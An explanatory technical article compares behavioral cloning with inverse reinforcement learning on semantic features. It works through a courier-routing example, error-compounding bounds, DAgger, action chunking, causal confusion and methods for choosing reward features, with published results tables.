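# Specifying an Agent's Goal from Demonstrations: Learned Rewards on Semantic Features versus Policy Imitation

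## Two ways to learn a goal from examples

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns how to do a task from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing it. It helps when a goal is easier to show than to write down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. An engineer can award +1 for every action that brings the speeds of the merging car and its neighbor closer together, and −1 for every action that does the opposite. But a good merge also depends on the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the engineer has to add reward terms for those and balance all the terms by trial and error. The agent could instead learn from existing recordings of drivers on entry ramps.

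*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, compares two ways to use such recordings. Behavioral cloning trains the agent to predict what the demonstrator would do in each situation, and the agent then does that. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, under which the demonstrations look like good choices. The agent then plans, or trains by trial and error, to get a high score. Some advocates of IRL build the reward function from properties that people can name. They argue that this makes the agent's goal traceable, reduces computation and lets the goal carry over to new settings.

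Authors use the same terms differently. Gammelli and colleagues use "imitation learning" for both approaches, as does the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025). *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses it only for cloning. Its statement that imitation learning "only works in the training regime" is therefore about cloning, and the paper recommends IRL as the remedy. A reader who assumes the broader meaning will take the statement as a criticism of both approaches. "Apprenticeship learning" is also ambiguous, since Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list it as another name for the whole field, while other authors use it for a particular method that learns a reward.

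### A courier and three routes

Suppose a delivery company wants a robot to choose routes the way its best human courier does. Three routes lead from the depot to a customer.

| Route | Total minutes | Minutes in a pedestrian zone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 0 |

Only two of the routes are open on any given day. In the company's records, the courier takes B 80% of the time when A and B are open, and C 60% of the time when B and C are open. The records contain no day with A and C open.

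In standard terms, the state is everything about the situation that matters to the decision, which here is the pair of open routes. The action is the route the courier takes. The dynamics are the rule for how actions change the state. For example, choosing B puts the courier at the customer's door 14 minutes later. A policy gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. A reward function scores states or actions, and the agent tries to get a high total score over the episode. A demonstration is one recorded sequence of states and actions. Each of the courier's demonstrations contains one choice, so the horizon T, the number of steps in an episode, is 1. A street-by-street version might have forty steps. The states, actions, dynamics, reward function and horizon together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state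 and action.

In its simplest form, a cloned policy is a table with two rows. When A and B are open, the robot takes B with probability 0.8, and when B and C are open, it takes C with probability 0.6. Neither row includes minutes or pedestrians. If roadworks close B and leave A and C open, neither row applies. In practice, an engineer would more likely train a neural network on the records. The network would return an answer for every input, including a pair of routes that never came up, and that answer may be a good one if the inputs include the minutes and the pedestrian zone. Either way, the robot learns a mapping from situations to actions.

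A learned reward stores something else. If the company scores each route by the two columns of the table, the reward is

R = w₁ × (total minutes) + w₂ × (minutes in the pedestrian zone),

and all the learning goes into the two feature weights, w₁ and w₂. Both should come out negative, since the courier seems to dislike long trips and to dislike the zone even more. Route A then scores 10w₁ + 4w₂, route B scores 14w₁ and route C scores 12w₁. With A and C open, the robot compares two of these numbers and takes the route with the higher one, though nobody ever showed it such a day.

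The reward also loses information that the cloned policy keeps. Recovering the 80% and the 60% from the scores requires a further assumption about how often the courier takes the lower-scoring route. The courier may also like B because a good bakery lies on it. The cloned policy reproduces that preference without representing the reason for it. The reward has no feature for bakeries, so the preference is either lost or changes the weight on another feature.

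Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Cloning copies the expert's right turn at a particular intersection, and it can fail at intersections the expert never visited. IRL can instead learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs. The example favors IRL because it assumes that speed limits and stop signs are among the features and that the expert was responding to them.

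### What makes a feature semantic

A feature is a number that summarizes one aspect of a state or an action. It is semantic if a person can name the property and check the number. The number of minutes the courier spends in the pedestrian zone is a semantic feature because two people with a map and the courier's location log would get the same number.

A pixel's brightness is measurable too, but it has no stable meaning. The pixel at row 200, column 310 of the robot's camera image shows a pedestrian in one frame and a wall in the next, so no fixed weight on its brightness could express a preference about pedestrians. A hidden unit is one of the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between input and output, and training determines what it responds to. It may rise whenever people are near, but a researcher would have to establish that by experiment, and further training could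 change that response.

Early IRL relied on hand-picked features. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumed that the expert maximizes a weighted sum of known features, which is the form of the courier's reward. Later "deep" IRL trained networks to compute a reward directly from the raw state. Bobu and colleagues show why this requires more demonstrations, using the example of a robot arm that carries a cup past a laptop. A person demonstrates keeping the cup away from the laptop. From that one demonstration, the robot could equally conclude that the person wants the cup upright or just likes curved paths. Ruling out these other explanations takes many more demonstrations, and they must be varied. The robot needs far fewer if it already has distance to the laptop as a feature.

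A learned reward is not necessarily readable. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) write that traditional IRL methods yield black-box models that are hard to interpret and debug. They instead have a language model write the reward as program code, which a person can inspect.

Policies can also use semantic features. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one fixed set of behavioral features as input to both a reward, which weights and adds them, and a policy, which combines them nonlinearly. The choice between learning a reward and learning a policy is therefore separate from the choice between named features and raw input. An experiment that compares a reward on named features with a policy cloned from pixels changes both at once, so it cannot show which change caused a difference in results.

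### Where the argument started

Inferring preferences from behavior is older than the term inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists inverse optimal control (citing Kalman, 1964) and structural estimation (citing Rust, 1994) as earlier names for it. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought the problem to machine learning. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the view that a reward function is inherently more transferable than the policy of the agent it came from. They explain that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward function stays the same.

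Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended the approach for modeling how humans and animals learn and for building agents that succeed in a particular domain. They agreed that an agent can learn a policy directly from an expert, but thought the reward function often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior".

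Ng and Russell make a bolder claim in their best-known sentence, calling the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, quotes it in roughly that form, as a statement of fact. The longer quotation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* changes the sense by including the opening, where Ng and Russell describe this as the "presupposition" on which the entire field of reinforcement learning rests.

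They argued from the presupposition but did not test whether a learned reward is shorter, more robust or more transferable than a copied policy. Their paper works out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, finds that there are a great many, derives three algorithms for choosing among them and demonstrates the algorithms on simple problems.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) later examined mathematically one part of the presupposition, that a reward function can define any task. It considers three kinds of task and rewards that are Markov, which depend on the present situation and ignore the history. For each kind, it proves that some tasks in some environments have no such reward. For example, suppose the company wants the courier robot to alternate between routes A and B, but the state does not record yesterday's route. If one route scores higher, always taking it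 beats alternating; if they tie, every sequence is equally good. Adding yesterday's route to the state fixes this case. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and return one if it does. The presupposition is therefore not true of every task, but the proof does not show how well it holds for the tasks engineers actually set.

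### Three claims, stated so that they can fail

Advocates of rewards on semantic features now defend them on three criteria, traceability, cost and transfer, which do not correspond exactly to "succinct, robust, and transferable." A reward could do well on any one of the three criteria and badly on the others.

Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the features and weights that produced it. The 2026 payments paper claims only that, because the reward is a weighted sum, an analyst can tie each contribution (a weight times its feature) to a specific behavioral factor. For the courier robot, that means printing 10w₁ + 4w₂ next to 14w₁. *The Past and Present of Imitation Learning* (2020) makes a stronger claim, that inspecting the reward reveals what the agent is trying to optimize and gives some understanding of why it acts as it does. Anyone can check the arithmetic in the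 first claim by adding up the contributions. The second claim is about what drives the behavior, so to test it an engineer would have to change a weight or a feature and see whether the robot's choices change as the reward predicts.

The claim about efficiency is the least precise of the three. "Succinct" describes the length of a description, and a short description can take a lot of computation to find or use. A toy case does show the advantage in length. A city with 50 routes has 1,225 possible pairs, so a cloned table needs 1,225 probabilities, while the reward still needs only two weights, plus two measurements for each route. Whether this saves resources depends on which resource one measures.

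Fitting a policy or reward to the recordings takes both computation and human effort, and the method that needs less of one may need more of the other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* criticizes standard IRL for turning the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert into repeatedly solving a hard reinforcement learning problem. Bobu and colleagues, however, argue that a small set of relevant features reduces the human input that reward learning needs. The methods also differ in how much computation each decision takes. A cloned network produces its action in one pass, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list its fixed memory and prediction time among its advantages. A robot with a reward has to compare the options each time, unless it trains a policy on the reward in advance, after which each decision takes the same computation as it would for a clone of the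 same size. Finally, the methods differ in the work needed to reuse what the agent learned once something changes. If the city opens a new bridge, the company may have to record the courier again to update the clone, whereas with a reward it can measure the new route and keep the weights.

That last case also involves transfer, which is how well the result works in a new environment, regardless of the resources used to learn it. Suppose snow lengthens the trip on route C from 12 minutes to 20. The two-row policy still chooses C over B 60% of the time, but the reward favors B once someone updates the travel time. The agent's body can also change, and Gammelli and colleagues point out that the expert's best policy may not be the robot's best if the two differ in dynamics, shape or capabilities. If the customer wants something different, for example because the parcel is urgent medicine, the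 old weights describe the wrong goal and carrying them over would be a mistake. A fair test of transfer therefore changes the environment, keeps the goal fixed and gives the cloned policy the same features and updated values as the reward.

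## How a policy is copied from demonstrations

### From recordings to a policy

Behavioral cloning is supervised learning, the kind of training used to teach a program to label photographs. The engineer splits the demonstrations into pairs, each containing a state s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. A delivery recorded street by street in forty steps gives forty pairs. In the simplest version, training ignores which trip each pair came from and the order of the pairs.

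The engineer then chooses a family of candidate policies, usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, and searches for the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. In practice that means minimizing the log loss,

L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs and π(a | s) is the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s. A policy that gave every recorded action probability 1 would have a loss of zero, and a policy that treats a recorded action as nearly impossible pays a very large penalty for it.

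On days with A and B open, the courier took B 80% of the time. A policy that takes B with probability p has an average loss of −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p) on those days. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.93 at p = 0.99. It reaches its minimum of 0.50 at p = 0.8, so training reproduces the courier's frequencies.

At run time, the robot reads the state and the network returns a probability for each action. The robot samples an action from these probabilities, carries it out, and reads the next state. It does no planning, so it can reproduce the demonstrator's foresight only if the mapping from states to actions already captures it.

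In 1988, Dean Pomerleau presented ALVINN, an early example of behavioral cloning in which a neural network steered a vehicle from camera images. Cloning has since become a standard way to train robots. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026), researchers now use it to train vision-language-action models on large collections of human demonstrations. These models take camera images and a written instruction and return robot actions.

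Supervised fine-tuning of language models works the same way. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the demonstrations are example responses. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that language models that write one token at a time are based on cloning with log loss. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, say imitation learning is increasingly common for agents that predict words in a sentence or lines of a proof. Developers often follow fine-tuning with training against a learned reward.

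### How small mistakes add up

Training measures the policy's errors only in states that the demonstrator visited, but when the robot acts, its own actions determine which states come next. If the robot misses a turn, it may end up on a street the courier never uses. The records contain nothing about that street, so the policy's output there may be close to arbitrary, and the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this compounding error, a form of distribution shift caused by the agent's own actions.

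In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how much this can hurt performance, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and in the states the demonstrator visits, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε per step. Then over T steps, the policy's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT².

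*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition for why the agent's loss can grow with the square of T. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case the agent never recovers, so it loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over all t gives ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2.

With an error probability of ε = 0.001 per step and episodes of T = 100 steps, the agent makes no mistakes in about 90% of episodes. In the rest, it loses about half the steps on average, so the average loss over all episodes is about 5 steps. If it could recover immediately from each mistake, the average loss would be 0.1 steps.

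| Steps per episode (ε = 0.001) | Average loss if each mistake costs one step | Average loss if the agent never recovers | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The quadratic growth is a worst case. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem that reaches it, but growth is slower in many tasks because the agent can recover from mistakes. For example, a courier who misses one turn can often take the next.

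Ross and colleagues also showed the problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, they cloned a human's steering on a track that floats in space, and the kart can fall off. Recording more laps did not reduce the falls, because the human's laps were all similar and showed little about how to recover from a bad position. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where the planner had never been.

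DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a remedy for a cloned policy's mistakes. The policy first acts on its own, and the expert then gives the action they would have taken in each state it reached, including the bad ones. The engineer adds these answers to the data, retrains on everything and repeats the cycle. After the last cycle, the engineer keeps the version that does best in validation. In a kart-racing test on a floating track, each cycle used one lap, or about 1,000 data points, and after 15 cycles the kart no longer fell off.

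DAgger reduces the extra cost to order uTε, plus a term that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in states the learner reaches, and u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. With u = 1, the main term in the example is 0.1. If one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, u is itself of order T and the advantage disappears. DAgger also needs continued access to the expert. The delivery company would have to ask its courier repeatedly what she would do on streets she would never have entered.

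### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster and colleagues revised that view by counting demonstrations, where the earlier analysis had started from a given error per step. For a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that log-loss cloning falls short of the expert's expected total reward by at most

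8R × log(2N/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward an episode can give, N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. T does not appear. With a million candidates, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 0.1, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

This is because a copy can lose at most R in an episode, and only if it departs from the expert during that episode. If a candidate policy departs in 10% of episodes, each demonstration has a 10% chance of exposing it, however long the episodes are. This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which holds the error per step, ε, fixed. A policy with a fixed error per step departs in more episodes as T grows, so fewer demonstrations are needed to expose it.

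The result has conditions:

- The candidates must include the expert's own policy.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do. With separate parameters for each step, log N grows with T.
- The total reward must be normalized so that R does not grow with T. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T².

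An expert who acts partly at random, like the courier who takes B 80% of the time, is harder to copy. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller can take a hundred times as many demonstrations. If each step can earn up to 1, the worst case again needs on the order of T² demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, no interactive method does better than log-loss cloning in general. DAgger can still do better on particular problems. They construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy but a mistake in it is easy to correct. DAgger learns the correction from a few episodes, while cloning has to learn the first action.

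Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. The shortfall did not grow noticeably with the horizon for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a text task where the model had to close open brackets in the right order, because longer strings require a more complex expert. In all these experiments the expert was a neural network and the copy had the same architecture, so the candidates were guaranteed to include the expert. When the expert is a person, the candidates may not include them. The kart's controller was a linear function of the colors in a 25-by-19-pixel image, which almost certainly could not reproduce a person's steering. When no candidate matches the expert, the shortfall can again grow with the horizon, so the kart's falls do not contradict the theorem.

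### Continuous actions

The argument about departures assumes that a copy can match the expert's action exactly, which is possible when the action is discrete, such as a route or a token. With a continuous action such as a steering angle, the copy will depart at practically every step, since turning the wheel 3.1001 degrees where the expert turned it 3.1 counts as a departure. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the quadratic bound and the result of Foster and colleagues both depend on exact matching, so neither carries over to continuous actions.

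They instead prove a much worse result. They construct problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies out quickly. Even so, the copy's error when it acts exceeds the error achievable on the expert's data by a factor of at least order 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling. 1.05ᵀ is about 130 at T = 100 and 17,000 at T = 200. The learner does not know the dynamics, and the demonstrations fit two different systems. A policy that imitates the expert well enough on one system makes the other unstable, and small errors then grow at every step.

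The theorem applies to any method that learns a simple policy from recordings alone, including IRL without further interaction. A simple policy responds smoothly to the current state, ignores the past, and has either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. The construction no longer works if any of these restrictions is dropped. But if the system itself may be unstable, even a policy that isn't simple has exponential error in the worst case when the expert's own recordings are the only data.

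Robot engineers had already dropped one of the restrictions for practical reasons. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before observing again. Lazzati and colleagues write that nearly every large-scale effort to train robot policies since ACT, a 2023 system, has used action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a stable system, sufficiently long chunks keep the error within a constant multiple of the training error, whatever the horizon, and that the required length is modest. This guarantee does not hold if the policy predicts ten actions but the robot executes only the first.

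Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking doesn't always work, because it depends on the system being stable. Robot arms are often stable because a low-level controller pulls the arm toward the position the policy commands. For unstable systems, they propose adding small random disturbances while the expert acts and recording the action the expert intended. The data then include the expert's corrections to small deviations, and nobody has to query the expert again after training starts.

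Researchers are still studying why chunking works in practice. Lazzati and colleagues compared it with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step based on an observation from several steps earlier. Their tests included Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, and Tool Hang, a harder task.

| Policy | Success on Libero-90 | Success on Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time, current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
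| Chunks of actions | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action at a time, delayed observation | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One action at a time, randomly varied delay | 93.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking even though it makes as many decisions as the ordinary policy, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main benefit there. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation helps because fewer errors had accumulated when the robot made it. It also helps the policy copy human pauses. People opening a drawer stop briefly at the handle, and a policy given only the current observation has no information about how long the robot has already waited. On Tool Hang, a single delay was not enough, but varying the delay recovered most of the gain. Lazzati and colleagues think this is because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several past moments, and using all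 of these predictions works like averaging several models.

Despite the exponential worst case in the theorem, a plain one-step policy still completed more than two thirds of the Libero-90 tasks. Lazzati and colleagues also note that when the robot takes absolute position commands, the comparable worst-case growth is closer to T² than to an exponential.

Another remedy is to keep the demonstrations available at run time, as in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026). The policy looks up the recorded states most similar to the current one. It predicts an action from each recorded state and that state's difference from the current one, then combines the predictions. This improved on standard cloning by 15–46% across simulated control and manipulation tasks, without new data or further help from an expert.

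### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can predict the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly and still have learned the wrong rule. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine studied this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells their best-known example. A camera in a car records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light stays on while the driver keeps the pedal down, so in the recordings it is an excellent predictor of braking. A cloned policy can therefore reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. When that policy drives, the light comes on only if the car is already braking, so the policy may not brake for a pedestrian in the road.

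A policy that couldn't see the dashboard could not make this mistake, which is why de Haan and colleagues say that more information can lead to worse performance. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the problem, because the dashboard light predicts braking just as well in those recordings and stops predicting it only when the policy takes control.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other cases. A driving policy that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. A policy that receives past observations can learn to repeat its last action. Current robot policies also pick up on backgrounds and camera angles. In a real-robot test in *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred mostly with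 one background color, so the policy could rely on the color. After the researchers removed the demonstrations that caused failures, mainly horizontal pulls in front of a white background, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

The real cause of an expert's action may also be missing from the recordings, a case that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) considers. Suppose the courier avoids the pedestrian zone on market days, and the company records the number of parcels but not the market. If market days bring more parcels, the clone may learn to avoid the zone whenever there are many parcels, and it would then take the detour on busy days in December even when there is no market.

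De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes by intervention, either by letting the policy act in the environment or by querying the expert. DAgger can help for the same reason, since the expert will label states "brake" when the light is off and a pedestrian is ahead. Other methods change what the policy learns to represent. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that its method's success drops substantially less than that of comparable methods when the camera, lighting or background changes. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* argues, however, that each form of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or expensive expert queries.

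Named features offer some protection, because an engineer who builds the input from a short list can leave the dashboard light off it, but only if the engineer recognizes that the policy could wrongly rely on the light. Learning a reward does not remove this danger. *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's comparisons had the same fault.

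### Where the goal is

A cloned policy has a goal only in the sense that its actions tend toward one. The courier's two-row table has no entry for her dislike of the pedestrian zone. In a neural network, whatever corresponds to that dislike is spread over parameters that also produce the rest of the policy's behavior.

An advantage of leaving the goal implicit is that nobody has to write it down correctly. Foster and colleagues' guarantee holds for any reward function that meets their conditions, including one nobody has thought of. A close enough copy of the courier does about as well as she does whether the reward is for speed, safety or visits to the bakery.

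A copied policy is hard to adjust when the company wants something slightly different. If the city asks the company to keep robots out of the pedestrian zone at lunchtime, the company has no reward weight to change. It can record new demonstrations and retrain, or add a hand-written rule that overrides the policy. Retraining may also change behavior that the company wanted to keep.

Vision-language-action models take a written instruction that anyone can edit, which may offer a way around this, but only if the policy learned to rely on the instruction. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reviews work that found some policies tying their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignoring the instruction, and some models whose behavior hardly changes when someone alters the wording.

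Cloning also copies the demonstrator's faults, because the log loss falls when the policy matches the recorded action, whether or not that action was good. If the courier takes a wrong turn on 3% of her trips, the policy with the lowest loss takes it on 3% of its trips too. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that flawed experts can pass on errors, particularly in edge cases, and that some newer methods reduce the expert's influence where the data look unreliable. Those methods need other evidence of what good behavior is, because the recordings alone do not show which of the courier's choices were mistakes and which were preferences.

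## Where the semantic features come from

Someone has to choose the two features in the courier's reward, and leave out the bakery, before anyone can fit the weights. Engineers can write the list of features by hand, as in early inverse reinforcement learning. Later methods build the list from the demonstrations, let users teach the robot the features, or use a language model to identify the relevant ones.

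### Why a short list needs fewer demonstrations

With two features, one recorded choice rules out many rewards. As long as extra minutes count against a route, only the ratio of the weights affects which route scores highest, so we can set w₁ to −1. Suppose the courier takes the route she prefers, and she chooses B (14 minutes) when A (10 minutes, 4 of them in the zone) is also open. Then −14 must be greater than −10 + 4w₂, so w₂ is below −1. This bound applies to every pedestrian street in the city. If the reward instead scored each of 5,000 streets separately, the same choice would constrain only the scores of the streets on routes A and B.

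Bobu and colleagues use statistical learning theory to explain the saving, arguing that a finite set of features leaves fewer functions to distinguish using demonstrations. As a simplified example, if each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, five features allow 3⁵ = 243 rewards, while 19 raw measurements allow 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion. The number of demonstrations needed to identify the right reward typically grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as in Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning. By that rule, learning a reward from the 19 measurements takes about four times as many demonstrations as learning one from the five features.

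The real gap is often larger, because a weighted sum of raw measurements cannot express many of the things people care about. For example, the distance between a robot's hand and a laptop depends on the squared differences between their coordinates. A learner that starts from coordinates therefore needs a more flexible function, usually a neural network, which is one reason deep IRL needs more demonstrations.

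A list that omits a relevant feature, however, may exclude the correct reward altogether, and more demonstrations will not bring it back.

### Features written by experts

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) set out to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS traces from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and matched them to a map with over 300,000 road segments. They described each segment by road type, speed and number of lanes, and each junction by the kind of turn the driver made. This let them describe a whole route with 22 numbers, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. From these numbers, the method learned how undesirable each kind of road and turn is to a driver.

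After training on about 1,850 trips, Ziebart and colleagues tested the weights on 7,403 others. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route, with no learning, gave 72.4%, so most of the accuracy came from the map and the planner. Still, the same 22 weights worked for every destination in the city. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a model of the driver's choice at each junction would need separate probabilities for every destination and every context, such as a road closure, and would have very little data for each.

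Their list of features does not include time of day or weather. They acknowledge that it therefore cannot explain a driver who avoids a road only during rush hour, or a steep street only in winter. A fixed weight can at best make that kind of road slightly unattractive all the time.

Engineers at Volkswagen used the same approach for driving style. Their planner generates about 4,000 possible maneuvers in every planning cycle and picks the one with the highest reward. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) defined 12 features and compared learned weights with an expert's hand-tuned weights. Learning started from the expert's weights and brought the planned path 22% closer to a human driver's on a straight test segment and 4% closer on a curvy one. They write that the method needs no prior knowledge "except the defined features".

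Learning the reward from demonstrations removes the need to tune its weights by hand, but an engineer still has a lot of work to do in deciding which attributes matter and how to measure them. Even for a feature as simple as "minutes in the pedestrian zone", the engineer must decide whether a minute at six in the morning should count as much as a minute at noon.

A follow-up paper extended the list to 15 features. In *Driving Style Encoder* (2019), Rosbach, James and colleagues include:

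- seven features of the motion itself, such as acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and delay in changing lanes;
- four features of position, such as distance from the center line and from the curbs;
- four broader ones, such as room to maneuver and minimum progress.

The longer list did not solve their main problem, that no single set of weights suited every situation. Keeping to the center of the lane matters on a straight road, but a good driver strays from it in a bend. They trained a neural network to output 15 new weights for each planning cycle. During training, this reduced the expected distance from human driving by 78%, compared with 60% for one fixed set. On test drives in Hamburg, the network did 13% better than weights fitted specifically to stopping and starting at traffic lights, but worse than the simpler methods at plain lane following. An engineer can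 read the 15 weights in any cycle, but not why the network produced them.

### Features built or selected by an algorithm

Any weighted sum has trouble representing preferences that depend on two things at once. For example, if a driver likes to speed except near police cars, the weight on speeding would have to be positive on an open road and negative near the police. Adding a feature that equals 1 only when the car is speeding *and* a police car is near solves this.

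Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build such combinations automatically. Their algorithm takes demonstrations and a large collection of simple component features, such as the car's speed and lane. It returns logical conjunctions of the components that are relevant to the demonstrated behavior, along with a reward defined on them. They tested it on a simulated highway, with an "outlaw" of the kind just described among the demonstrators. The comparison included Abbeel and Ng's method and maximum margin planning, an IRL method that looks for weights under which the demonstrated path scores clearly higher than the alternatives. It also included a "boosted" version of maximum margin planning that adds constructed features. The researchers helped this version by starting it from a relevant speed feature.

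| Method (outlaw driver) | Wrongly predicted actions | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
| Levine and colleagues | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| Boosted maximum margin planning, with help | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

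The error rates in the first column are a poor guide to how the cars drove. Maximum margin planning's error rate was only three percentage points higher than the new algorithm's, but its car soon slowed to the lowest speed. The boosted version had almost the same error rate as the new algorithm, but its car often sped past the police, something the demonstrator avoided doing.

Levine and colleagues blame the large number of irrelevant features, which the older method cannot discard. How much irrelevant features hurt depends on the learning method. Ziebart and colleagues show that for their method, the bound on the error in the measured feature averages depends only on the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 22 features to 484 doubles that term. Margin-based methods, they note, rely on techniques that scale linearly, so the same increase would make the term 22 times larger.

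A person still has to supply the components that the conjunctions combine. Bobu and colleagues object that these components are hand-engineered integers, that the algorithm does not suit continuous states, and that the reward has to be expressible as logical conjunctions. The learned reward can also transfer only to places where the components are well defined. For example, a reward that uses pedestrian zones cannot be computed in a new city that has no map of them.

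In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) start instead from the raw state, which for their simulated walking robots is mainly joint angles and velocities. Their candidate features are the state variables and products of up to three of them. A robot with 17 state variables has 1,139 such candidates, too many to fit reliably from 150 demonstrations.

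To shorten the list, they assume that the demonstrator produces high-reward trajectories more often, with the logarithm of a trajectory's probability equal to its total reward plus a constant. They estimate each demonstration's probability from how common its states and transitions are in the data. Then they test each candidate feature separately and keep those whose totals over a demonstration best track that estimate. IRL fits the weights afterwards. The resulting rewards have 10 to 20 parameters, while the neural network rewards used for comparison have 609.

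The table shows how much true reward a new policy earned after training on each learned reward. AIRL learns the reward as a neural network.

| Simulated robot | Selected features | All state variables | Hand-picked features | AIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,514 | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker2d | 3,108 | 1,157 | 1,233 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 2,110 | 1,222 | 975 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
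| Ant | 2,236 | 1,681 | 1,095 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The selected features outperformed the researchers' hand-picked ones on all four robots. The Ant policy scored higher than its expert, but this is weak evidence that it performs better, because both scores varied by nearly 1,000 points.

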